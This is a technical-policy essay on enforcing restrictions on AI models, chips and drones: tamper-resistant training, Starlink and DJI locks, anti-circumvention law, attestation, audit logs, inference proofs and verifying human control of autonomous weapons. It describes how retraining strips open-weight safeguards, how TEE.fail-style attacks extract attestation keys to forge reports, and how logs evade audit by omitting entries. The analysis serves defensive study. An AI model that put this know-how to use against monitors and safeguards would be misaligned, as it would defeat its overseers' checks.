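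The proof rules out a universal method but not weaker ones. Barak and colleagues suggested one called indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. Sanjam Garg and colleagues published the first candidate construction in 2013, and in 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai built one based on assumptions that cryptographers had studied for years. No published construction seems fast enough to run a neural network.

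Even perfect scrambling of the model's parameters wouldn't stop a police unit from using it to follow demonstrators, because the unit can run the program without reading them. The supplier could scramble the licence check in with the detector, but the check has to rely on the time and location that the owner's machine reports, which the owner can falsify. The supplier could instead make the program require a fresh signature from it for every frame, but then the supplier would have to be online all the time and might as well host the model.

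For these reasons, serious DRM depends on hardware. Games consoles and phones keep their keys in a protected part of the processor, which also generates the attestation of running software. Breaking in then takes equipment and skill, and sometimes destroys the chip.

### Training a model to resist retraining

Open weights come without a device, so researchers have tried to put the lock into the parameters themselves. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) proposed training a model so that it stays useful for its intended task but is expensive to adapt to a forbidden one. During training, the developer simulates an attacker who takes the current parameters θ and retrains them on the forbidden task for *k* steps. The developer then adjusts θ so that the attacker ends up with a poor model:

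minimise: error on the permitted task(θ) − λ × error on the forbidden task(θ after *k* attacker steps)

The number λ sets how much weight the developer gives to blocking. In a small experiment, a language model could still identify people's professions from short biographies but became hard to adapt to identifying their gender. This is encouraging for preventing surveillance, which often involves inferring personal traits from text. But *Self-Destructing Models* aimed only to increase the computing, data and skill an attacker needs, and warned that no strategy, including licences, prevents harmful uses on its own.

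The weak point is that the developer simulates an attack that stops after *k* steps, while a real attacker can continue. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) adopts a rule from earlier security research that doubling the attacker's steps should not make the attack more successful. The rule is sensible because almost any real attacker who can run 100 steps can also run 1,000. The paper also reports that the original conclusions about two well-known defences, RepNoise and TAR, no longer held when researchers repeated the attacks with different random seeds or ordinary changes to the training set-up. It extends the testing to six defences and examines why they weaken as retraining continues.

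Researchers and developers have been slow to test how well safeguards resist tampering. *TamperBench* (2026), which puts 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering, reports that researchers use different attacks and measures, so their defences can't be compared. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported trying hostile retraining before release. In November, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concluded that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail across the range of changes a user can make to a model. Anyone who publishes weights in 2026 should assume that a moderately skilled user can remove the safeguards.

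In non-transferable learning, which Lixu Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer trains a model to be accurate on permitted kinds of input and wrong on others. A drone's person detector trained this way might find people on hillsides but miss them in city squares. This is about as close as a lock in the weights can get to restricting what a flight is used for, but the detector would also miss survivors after an earthquake in a city. Ziming Hong and colleagues showed in 2024 that this kind of barrier is fragile too.

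Better training would not solve another problem. Each of these methods blocks a forbidden ability while keeping a permitted one, so it can work only if the two abilities are different. Giving a recipe for a nerve agent is mostly separate from the abilities that permitted uses need. But the drone detector uses the same ability to find a hiker and to find a target, so a model that couldn't find targets would be no use to rescuers. The supplier can at least leave out features rescuers don't need, such as recognising the same person in two frames. The police unit would then have to get that feature elsewhere, and plenty of software provides it.

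### Leaving dangerous data out

A developer can also remove dangerous material before training, because users can't extract information that a model never learned. In 2025, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of a language model's training data. The filtered model withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on such text, far more than most other defences had. It could still use dangerous information in the prompt. This is a significant weakness in preventing targeting, because an analyst supplies the reports and the model only has to sort them.

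*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) has since cast doubt on the retraining result, arguing that how fast a model relearns something depends on how its parameters are arranged as well as on what it knows. For example, if a toy model with parameters *a* and *b* outputs *a* × *b* × *x*, the pairs (2, 3) and (1, 6) give the same output for every *x*. But a small standard training step changes the product *ab* in proportion to *a*² + *b*², which is 13 for (2, 3) and 37 for (1, 6), so the second model learns almost three times as fast.

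By rearranging an unfiltered model's parameters, the researchers could, with little effort, give it the resistance to retraining that the filtered model had seemed to have. They conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance once this is taken into account. A model without the knowledge is still less useful to somebody who doesn't retrain it, but armies do retrain models. The Chinese researchers who adapted Llama for intelligence work used only about 100,000 records, and CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes Russian developers adapting Llama, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek models.

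### Chips that need a licence

Offline licensing puts the lock in the processor. The supplier signs a short file that allows one particular chip a set amount of computing. When the chip has used up its allowance, it stops or slows down until somebody loads a new file. The file can be delivered on a memory stick, so the scheme works even on an air-gapped network, where the supplier otherwise has no way to end a use. Offline licensing would have given Anthropic the power that the Pentagon accused it of having over systems already in use, which suggests that military customers would object to it. No US law appears to require such licences.

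Location checks have got further. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a built-in key and returns it. Since no signal travels faster than light, an answer that takes *t* seconds puts a limit on the distance:

distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × *t* / 2

A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds is at most 600 kilometres away, so it can't be in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore. A slow answer proves very little, because networks are often slow for reasons unrelated to distance.

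The Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of exported chips, had not become law by mid-November 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that it was one of three chip-security bills that might go into the Senate's annual defence bill. The industry's trade association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him the company could do it. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

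The bill is also looser than its title suggests. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examines the version that a House committee passed in March. The Commerce Department would choose among several mechanisms, including location signals and periodic audits at the buyer's site, and would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman, who admits to having no legal training, makes the fair point that a buyer who can see an audit coming has time to move chips.

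Under the committee's text, the checks are meant to detect chips that have been "illegally diverted", or smuggled. An approved buyer could therefore use a chip to watch its own population and still pass every check. The bill concerns advanced AI chips sold abroad, so it would not apply to a US police department, and probably not to the small computer on a drone. Such small parts are hard to control. CSIS finds that Russia's autonomous drones are still built on commercially available Western technology, despite sanctions and export controls.

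#### Why the chip can't recognise the use

A processor running the drone detector only multiplies and adds arrays of numbers, and it does the same arithmetic whether the detector sends its points to a mountain rescuer or a missile.

A chip can measure how much work it does, which helps against someone training a very large model but not against someone running the object detector YOLO11n. YOLO11n needs about 6.5 billion operations per frame, or roughly 200 billion a second for ordinary video. A data-centre chip can do around a million billion a second, so following a demonstration would use about one five-thousandth of its capacity.

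A stricter design would let the chip run only models that the supplier had signed, just as a games console runs only approved games. This would block a homemade targeting model. But the police unit could still run the rescue detector, because the supplier would have signed it.

### DJI's flight limits and its ban on combat

Whole devices have sensors, so their makers can lock them so that they work only in certain conditions. DJI, the Chinese company that makes the best-known small drones, has tried both a technical lock and a written ban.

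DJI introduced no-fly zones as a lock on its drones in 2013. The drones compared their position with a map and would not fly in restricted areas, such as those around airports, unless the pilot had an unlocking licence from the company. DJI has since turned the zones into warnings, in Europe in 2024 and, according to its announcement to US customers, in the United States from 13 January 2025. It then extended the change to all remaining markets and said it would close the unlocking service in early 2026 (DJI, 2025).

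DJI defends the decision by pointing out that regulators never made such locks compulsory in more than ten years. It also says that pilots with official permission to fly still had to wait for a DJI employee to review their request, and that this was worst for public safety agencies doing life-saving work. That is a serious objection to any lock on a rescue drone. DJI also claims that the system was always educational and never a means of enforcement, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that it stopped drones from taking off.

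It is unclear how many dangerous flights the lock prevented. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, cites data in which 58% of flights in certain mapped areas exceeded the altitude limit, and says that DJI's system used to prevent this. But it gives no comparable figure from before the change, and the areas with altitude limits are not the same as the zones where DJI used to block flight. The lock was designed for air safety, not to stop pilots from watching people where flying was allowed.

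DJI relied on distributors' promises to keep its drones out of combat. Its policy, which DroneDJ (2022) reprinted, commits distributors not to sell to customers who "clearly plan" to use the products for military purposes and not to help modify them for military use. DJI said it would drop partners who broke this commitment. In April 2022, after reports that both Russian and Ukrainian forces were flying its drones, DJI suspended sales in the two countries to keep the drones from being used in combat, according to Gordon (2022).

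The ban hardly affected the war. In 2026, dev.ua still counted DJI's Mavic and Matrice among the most widely deployed tactical tools, and Ukraine's defence ministry was buying them for the front. RBC-Ukraine attributed shortages in Ukrainian units to restrictions on supplies from China. In September 2025, a US federal judge ruling on DJI's challenge to its Pentagon listing as a Chinese military company found that its technology has "substantial theoretical and actual military application", whatever its policies prohibit (DroneXL, 2025). A buyer in a third country can order a hundred drones for a survey firm and drive them to the front, and neither the distributor's promise nor anything inside the drones prevents this.

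### Robot makers' pledges

Makers of walking robots have also relied mostly on contract terms. Boston Dynamics forbids buyers of its four-legged Spot to use it to harm or intimidate people, and can refuse to service or update a robot whose owner breaks this rule. In 2021 the art collective MSCHF put a paintball gun on a Spot and let people fire it over the internet, despite Boston Dynamics' public objections.

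The following year Boston Dynamics, the Chinese company Unitree and four other makers pledged not to arm their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to look into technical features that would make the robots harder to arm. In 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog carrying a rifle at a military exercise in Cambodia. The robot looked very much like a Unitree product.

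A technical lock would be difficult because the robots are sold to carry things. A rifle puts a few kilograms of load on the motors, much like a camera or a gas sensor. A maker could restrict the robot to approved, signed accessories, but a gun with its own trigger mechanism doesn't need an electronic connection to the robot.

### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the best evidence that a lock on a device can stop a military use. A Starlink terminal works only while SpaceX lets it connect to its satellites, and SpaceX can tell where the terminal is and how fast it is moving.

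Starlink was never officially on sale in Russia, but Russian forces got terminals through other countries and by the end of 2025 were mounting them on attack drones. This let operators steer the drones in real time over long distances, with little risk of jamming. Ukraine asked SpaceX for help in January 2026, and SpaceX first cut off terminals moving above a speed that strike drones usually exceed. The Record's *Ukraine tightens controls on Starlink terminals to counter Russian drones* gives the limit as about 75 km/h, while *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026) gives it as 90 km/h.

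In early February, SpaceX and Ukraine introduced a list of approved terminals, and every terminal not on it stopped working. According to *Countering russian drones*, by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, civilians had to register by taking an identity document and all their terminals to a public service centre, while businesses applied online and soldiers registered through military systems.

The terminals went dead along the whole front, and Russian infantry and drone teams there lost their live video. Serhii Beskrestnov, Ukraine's best-known electronic warfare specialist, overstated the effect when he said that Russian command had collapsed. Kolomychenko expected inconvenience and inefficiency, since the Russian army still had radios and cables. Kyiv Post's *Musk Shuts Down Russian Army Starlink Terminals in Ukraine* reports that the number of Russian glide bombs, which don't use Starlink,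 hardly changed. According to Euromaidan Press' *SpaceX’s Starlink block is already disrupting Russia’s elite drone unit as predicted*, the Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, noticed that Rubikon, an elite Russian drone unit, had stopped naming the places it hit. This is weak evidence by itself, since a unit can have other reasons to say less.

Ukraine then made its largest gains on its own territory in more than two years, according to Semafor. Ukrainian media reported gains of up to 300 square kilometres. An analyst quoted in The Moscow Times' *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (2026) called the loss of Starlink one of several causes, which seems about right. Russia tried to get terminals registered under Ukrainian names, but a terminal's location still showed when it was on the Russian side of the front. The same analyst thought Russia would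 need about three months, possibly longer, to scale up a substitute, while a Ukrainian drone commander quoted by Euromaidan Press expected the search for one to take about six months.

The list also cut off Ukrainians. Many units, especially in the National Guard and the Territorial Defence, used donated terminals that nobody had registered. Beskrestnov apologised, asked them to send in their details and promised that nobody would take the terminals away.

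Starlink's lock held where DJI's ban didn't, partly because the terminal depends on a network that SpaceX runs, and partly because anything not on the list was off by default. A front line also separated permitted users from forbidden ones, so a terminal's location was almost enough to determine its purpose. Most suppliers will never have that advantage. A rescue team and a police unit, for example, work in the same city, so location can't distinguish them.

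#### The same lock against Ukraine

In mid-October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connection above 160 km/h. The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) quotes Beskrestnov as saying that nobody had warned the army and that several missions had failed. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, accused Kyiv of breaking Starlink's terms by using the civilian service for lethal attacks, and said the company had closed that "loophole". He denied responsibility for the Starshield cap, saying it was up to the US government.

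Full service returned on 24 October, but the cap was back in November. The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Zelenskiy says restrictions still in place on Starshield, hampering operations inside Ukraine* that neither Musk nor the government had taken responsibility for it by then. SpaceX told Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, that there were no restrictions and that any trouble was technical. On 27 November, a senior Ukrainian soldier told Myronyshena (2026, *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*) that the cap applied only over Russian-occupied land, which doesn't sound like a technical fault. Ukraine was losing many medium-range strike drones and had cancelled some missions.

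The speed cap stopped some lethal strikes, which may have been its aim, but it also weakened Ukraine's air defence because a speed limit can't distinguish a drone attacking a depot from one protecting a power station. Ukraine defends its cities and power stations with interceptor drones, which ram Russian attack drones in the air and so have to be at least as fast as their targets. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports Zelensky's complaint that Russia's jet-powered drones were getting through to electrical substations because the interceptors lost their connection at 160 km/h. Russia was on course to launch up to 6,500 of these jet-powered drones in November, twelve times as many as in August.

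The lock that Ukraine had asked for in January had become a means of pressure on Ukraine by October, as critics of off-switches would have predicted. Ukraine's pilots found out about the change in flight. A supplier's contract should therefore state who may change such a limit and require notice of any change.

### The laws against breaking locks

Many countries prohibit breaking digital locks. In the US, Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 prohibits getting around a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also prohibits selling tools for doing so.

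A technical lock can give a use restriction legal force that a licence lacks. In *MDY v. Blizzard*, the Ninth Circuit found that using a game bot did not infringe copyright, but it held MDY liable under Section 1201 for selling the bot, because it evaded the software Blizzard used to keep bots out. By the same reasoning, a police contractor that defeats a drone's licence check could be liable even if the surveillance does not infringe copyright. The Federal Circuit takes a narrower view. In a 2004 case about garage door openers, it required some connection between breaking the lock and infringing copyright.

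Section 1203 also lets even a supplier that gave its detector away claim damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act or device. An integrator that sold 400 drones with the lock removed would owe between $80,000 and $1 million.

The lock has to guard a copyrighted work, though, and model weights may not be one. A supplier is in a stronger legal position if the same lock also protects the program that runs the model, since people wrote that program. A limit on where or how fast a drone flies controls the machine's behaviour, and it is doubtful that such a limit controls access to any copyrighted work.

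The most relevant exception to Section 1201 covers lawfully authorised investigative, protective, information security or intelligence activities of federal, state or local government, or of contractors working for them. A US police force or intelligence agency that broke the lock for authorised work would be exempt, and an army unit could argue that its work was "protective". The EU's 2001 copyright directive similarly bans breaking locks, but it also requires member states to keep certain copyright exceptions usable, including one for public security.

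Other US exceptions cover making programs work together, encryption research, and security testing with the permission of the computer's owner. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can add temporary exceptions, which have included good-faith security research on lawfully bought devices since 2016. Someone who buys a drone to test its surveillance lock is therefore fairly well protected. In 2024 researchers asked for a similar exception to test generative AI models for bias and other harmful outputs. The Copyright Office advised against it, mainly because it thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over accounts and not from Section 1201.

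## Checking at runtime that the restriction holds

A supplier that can't block a forbidden use may still be able to get evidence of it. The evidence can come from the processor, from a log, from a mathematical proof or from running the same job again. If M is the model, P the filter around it, x the input and y the output, these methods can establish roughly this:

M with filter P produced y from x

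A use restriction concerns who appears in the input and what someone does with the output, and a proof that the approved software ran doesn't establish either. A police unit following a demonstrator could truthfully prove that the approved detector and filter turned this frame into these eleven points, even if it then sent the points to a tracking program. Evidence about the computation is still useful, because an auditor who can't tell which software ran has little to compare with flight records and missing-person cases.

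### Attestation, from measurement to key

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor, meant to keep code and data safe from whoever controls the rest of the machine. If the drone service ran in one on the police unit's server, attestation would work like this:

1. The processor loads the detector and its filter into the protected area and computes a hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anybody alters a single bit. Engineers call this one the measurement.
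2. The auditor sends a random number, so that the unit can't reuse an old report. The processor puts the number and the measurement into a new report and signs it with a key that the chip protects. The report can also include a hash of one frame and its points.
3. The auditor checks the signature against certificates from the chip's maker and compares the measurement with that of the approved program.
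4. If both are right, the supplier's server sends the key that decrypts the detector's parameters, in a form that only the protected area can open. If somebody has removed the filter, the measurement differs and no key arrives.

The last step makes attestation a technical lock as well as a runtime check. On an air-gapped network, someone would have to carry the attestation report out and bring the key back in.

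A valid report shows that a genuine chip loaded exactly this program. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one chip maker's version of attestation, notes that this doesn't prove the code is correct. The auditor also needs an up-to-date list of approved measurements. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which applies attestation to public funding decisions, notes that the evidence depends partly on how current that list is. If the supplier fixes a hole in the filter but leaves the old version on the list, the unit can keep running the version with the hole.

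### When the suspect owns the machine

According to the primer, an auditor relying on AMD's chips has to trust that AMD has not built in a backdoor, guards its master keys and has written firmware without exploitable flaws. The auditor also has to trust whoever physically holds the server not to attack the hardware.

In 2025 researchers published attacks that require physical access to the hardware. The best known, *TEE.fail*, came from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The encryption turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text every time. *TEE Anchor* (2026) identifies this repetition as a major root cause of *TEE.fail* and a similar attack, Battering RAM. The *TEE.fail* team extracted secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments.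 SecurityWeek reports that these included attestation keys, which an attacker could also use to defeat the protection on Nvidia's AI chips. Someone with an attestation key can sign a false report that a machine ran particular software.

Intel and AMD answered that their products aren't meant to defend against attacks requiring physical access, according to SecurityWeek. That is reasonable for a bank that rents a cloud server and worries about the cloud company's software. With a use restriction, though, the party that holds the server is often the one that might break the restriction. A small police force probably won't attack its own processor, but an intelligence agency has the laboratory and the motive to do so. An attestation report from a server the agency holds is therefore little more trustworthy than its signed promise to comply.

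*TEE Anchor* points out that machines in guarded data centres resist these attacks better. A supplier could therefore require the system to be hosted by a company that neither side controls. Fixing the weakness itself requires changing how the processor encrypts memory. Engineers know how to do this, since an older Intel design for consumer machines resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption with every write.

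### Proof that a filter ran

Attestation can also show that a safeguard ran on a particular answer. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran an open-source program containing a safety filter in a protected environment on Amazon's cloud. The program loads a developer's private AI agent, passes its requests and answers through the filter, and returns each answer with a signed report. Anyone can check the report against the public code without seeing how the agent works.

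Filtering and answering took 25 to 38% longer than on an ordinary server. Producing a report added about a tenth of a second, and checking one took 5 milliseconds. The server cost 18.5 times as much as the small machine that would otherwise be enough, though the prices were only 19 cents and one cent an hour. When Jin and colleagues simulated cheating, the check detected all 10 attempts to change the filter and all 200 attempts to alter a report or an answer.

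The harmful-content filter that Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of its alarms were false. Because the filter has to be public, a dishonest developer can also practise evading it. Jin and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

A further gap in their set-up is that the language model and the model behind the content filter both ran on other companies' computers, and the protected program only called them. The report shows that the program sent its calls as the public code requires, but the auditor has to trust whoever answered them.

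Schnabl and colleagues (2025) propose "attestable audits", which apply the same method to safety tests. The model and the test run together in the protected environment, which signs the result along with a hash of the model. Users can later check that the same model is answering them. This would stop a supplier from having one model audited and selling another. For the drone service, it could show that the crowd filter had passed a test on agreed footage. The result would still mislead if the unit's flights looked nothing like that footage.

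### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A tamper-evident log links each entry to the one before. With H as the hash function, the link after entry n is

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), entry n)

If the police unit changes entry 412, every later link changes too. The unit could recompute them all, so it has to send the newest link to an auditor regularly, for instance every evening. Then the only entries it can rewrite without the auditor noticing are those added since it last sent a link.

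The links reveal almost nothing about the footage. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, illustrates this by hashing the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis into a 64-character string that nobody can turn back into the text. Short entries can be guessed, because an outsider who suspects that an entry is one of 10,000 possible case numbers can hash all 10,000 and look for a match. To prevent this, the unit should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

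This protects entries that exist. If the unit flies over a demonstration and never creates an entry, every link is still correct.

#### Sampling the entries

An auditor doesn't have to read the whole log. Suppose 0.1% of the logged jobs break the rule and the auditor inspects 3,000 at random. The chance of finding at least one breach is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^3000 ≈ 0.95

or 95%. This is nearly the same whether the log has 100,000 entries or 10 million. It falls quickly if the unit leaves breaches out:

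| What the unit logs | Share of entries that are breaches | Chance of finding at least one in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Every breach | 0.1% | 95% |
| Half of its breaches | 0.05% | 78% |
| One breach in ten | 0.01% | 26% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

An auditor who recognises only half of the breaches has the same 78% chance of finding one as an auditor whose log records only half of them. Sampling, like counting alerts per account, can easily miss a single act. If a log of 100,000 jobs contains one forbidden job, such as an air strike, an auditor who samples 3,000 jobs has a 3% chance of finding it.

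The auditor should choose the sample only after receiving the newest link, because otherwise the unit can alter the chosen entries first. To find missing entries, the auditor needs a count that the unit doesn't control, such as the drone's motor hours or air traffic control records. If a bystander's dated photograph shows the drone over a square and the log has no matching entry, that is stronger evidence about whether the log is complete than 3,000 clean entries.

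### Proving the calculation

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the chip. The customer publishes a commitment to the model, then proves that this model produced the output. The commitment is a kind of hash that fixes the model's parameters. In a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor learns nothing about the private inputs or parameters except that the calculation was correct.

Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a language model's computing time, gives an idea of how this can work. Suppose the customer says that multiplying the tables of numbers A and B gives C. The auditor picks a random column of numbers r and compares

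A(Br) with Cr

Checking this way that C is the product of A and B takes much less work than multiplying them. If all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime p, a wrong C passes with probability at most 1/p. Modern systems use similar but more elaborate random checks for every step of the model. They derive the random numbers from a hash of the customer's commitments, so the customer can't choose convenient numbers and the auditor needn't be present.

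These proofs have become much faster to produce. A comparison in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, took 92.5 seconds on one graphics card to prove 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a model with 32 billion parameters. That proof costs 6.4 cents at public prices. Proofs in *Sable* take 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation.

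The service in the earlier calculation about false alarms handles 10 million requests a day. If each request ran to 4,096 tokens, proving them all would cost $640,000 a day, while proving a random 3,000 would cost about $190. A supplier could therefore afford to demand proofs for a sample, but hardly for every request.

*Sable*'s proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would leak a secret model's parameters, and at 3,000 proofs a day that would take less than a week. *Sable* therefore suits open-weight models. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes as concurrent work, hides the parameters. It has proved outputs of a model with 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of them used for each token, at about 111 tokens a second on one chip. By default, though, each proof checks only one token, and if somebody cuts a reply short, the shortened version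 still passes.

Both systems replace the model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds in ways that vary from run to run. Solberg's version of one 32-billion-parameter model chooses the same next token as the original in 86.3% of cases. The customer therefore has to run the whole-number version, and the proofs don't cover an ordinary copy run elsewhere. Song (2026) aims in *FlashProve-Next* to prove replies from commercial services without changing how they calculate, but needed 450 seconds of graphics-card time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

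*Towards Verifiable AI* describes a much faster but weaker method. The server commits to every intermediate value in the calculation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals the values along a path through the network for the auditor to check. One check may miss a change to a small part of the calculation, so the auditor needs to run many.

Cost may not be the obstacle for the drone detector. One frame needs about a tenth of the arithmetic of one token from a 32-billion-parameter model. If a prover were equally efficient on both, an hour of video would cost less than 20 cents to prove, though nobody seems to have measured this. The proof would be just as valid if the drone had spent that hour filming a protest.

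### Running the job again

An auditor with a copy of the model can rerun some of the logged jobs and compare the results. Each rerun takes about as much computation as the original job and needs no special hardware, but the auditor sees the footage. The comparison is easy for the drone detector because it returns almost the same points each time.

Language models are harder to check because the same prompt can lead to different answers. One reason is that the software deliberately draws each token at random, using probabilities the model assigns. The auditor can repeat the draw by using the same random numbers. The other reason is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result. In common double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes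 the system-level variation to this effect. A tiny difference can change the next word, and the answers diverge from there.

*DiFR* (2025) reports that replaying the model with shared random numbers detects even subtle changes in how a supplier runs it. The method still needs some adjusting for speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a smaller model drafts tokens for the larger one to check. Small software differences can also spoil the comparison. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of software that skips the random draw when only one candidate token is left. If the auditor's software makes the draw anyway, the two sets of random numbers no longer match from then on. The customer therefore has to record its exact software and settings along with the prompt. On a classified network, the auditor would also need a security clearance.

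### From human to machine control in one line

With weapons, the restriction concerns who decides to attack. Take an armed drone that uses the detector to propose targets and fires when an officer confirms. Its program might contain this rule:

fire if score > 0.9 and officer has confirmed

If someone deletes the last four words, the drone attacks whatever scores above 0.9. The aircraft, camera, detector and gun stay the same. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) says that converting such a system to full autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Most armies would refuse to show an inspector the program. Even an inspector who read it could not be sure it would stay in use, because the army could install the other version overnight.

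Arms inspectors are used to measuring physical properties, such as the neutron emissions that they used to tell missile types apart under the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has nothing comparable yet. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence went further and called arms control of AI weapons "currently technically unverifiable" (quoted in Altmann, *Verification Is Possible*, 2024).

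#### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann's way round this is to give up on inspecting what a weapon could do, and check afterwards who controlled each attack. They designed the scheme for an international treaty, but a contract with an outside auditor could use the same steps:

1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
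2. When the operator orders an attack, a sealed device on the console computes a hash of the last stretch of this record and adds the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
3. The console sends the hash and time to another glass box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fired and a hash of the weapon's own data.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the hashes. The army keeps the videos and other records.
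5. Months later, when the records no longer matter to the fighting, the organisation asks for some of them, at random or because something looked suspicious. It hashes them again and compares the results.

The time recorded at the console must be earlier than the time recorded on the weapon, or the order can't have caused the shot. The hash on the weapon also shows that it was in contact with that console. Altmann lists signs that should prompt a request, such as reactions too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than the army has operators to control.

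The scheme requires little of an army. Armed forces already routinely record remote attacks, and the hashes would be useless to a spy. But it has the same weakness as the police unit's log, since an army could keep some drones without glass boxes. It could also say that the enemy had destroyed a console and its records. And a hash can show that a recording hasn't changed since it was hashed, but not that the recording is true. Faking a video of an operator's hands was hard in 2013 but no longer is, although the fake would have to be ready by the time of the shot.

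Altmann concedes that the glass boxes still need development and testing and that someone should study cheating systematically. He also hoped for a ban before such weapons spread, while armies had little to give up. By August 2026, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) was describing them as "already a reality". Diplomacy hasn't helped much. In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected that the UN draft no longer called on states to ensure that the effects of these weapons are "traceable and explainable" to the people responsible. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also asked negotiators to restore those concepts. Without such a duty, an army has no particular reason to install anything like a glass box.

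#### Inspecting only part of the weapon

Mittelsteadt tries to make advance inspection tolerable by limiting what inspectors see. The army divides the drone's systems into "quarantine zones", which stay secret and which inspectors assume to contain AI, and "verification zones", which they may examine. The mechanism that releases the weapon goes into a verification zone. A small program, the checkpoint, controls every instruction that enters that zone. It could accept coordinates from a secret navigation system but accept the command to fire only from the operator's console. The inspectors read the checkpoint's code but never see inside the quarantine zones.

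To detect later changes, inspectors keep a hash of the inspected code and compare it at the next visit. Mittelsteadt also suggests a sensor that learns the pattern of radio emissions from the drone's electronics and raises an alarm if it changes. In research funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time. But Mittelsteadt admits that stray fields and ageing circuits could disturb the readings, and a drone near the front flies among radars and jammers.

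Mittelsteadt also proposes looking for AI chips, on the theory that AI can't control a weapon release that has no AI chip and no connection to one. This might work for large aircraft, but small drones can run a detector on an ordinary processor, as Mittelsteadt acknowledges.

The checkpoint is the best of these ideas because it covers exactly the line of code that matters. It can establish that the command came from the operator's console, but not that a person pressed the button, because a program can produce the same command.

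*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses fitting military systems with secure devices that check whether agreed rules are being followed. It warns that if a device only verifies, the army could stop the verification and break its commitment at any moment. A device that also enforces the rules would give a stronger guarantee, but it would be a lock on the weapon, and few armies would accept one that another state had helped to design. More inspection also reveals more secrets, a problem that War on the Rocks considers central to arms control for AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is cautiously optimistic about verification in general, but doubts that tools from industry will protect secrets as well as states demand.

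A ban can still be useful when verification is weak. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which analysed 128 arms control treaties from 1817 to 2021, found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight. Gubrud and Altmann note that states regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But those weapons were never expected to give much advantage, whereas autonomy lets a drone keep fighting after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

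### Lavender and the 20-second approval

People may exercise very little judgement even when a system has a perfect record of human control. In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to choose people in Gaza to kill (summarised in Meyer, 2024, *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands*). Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one point its list had as many as 37,000 names.

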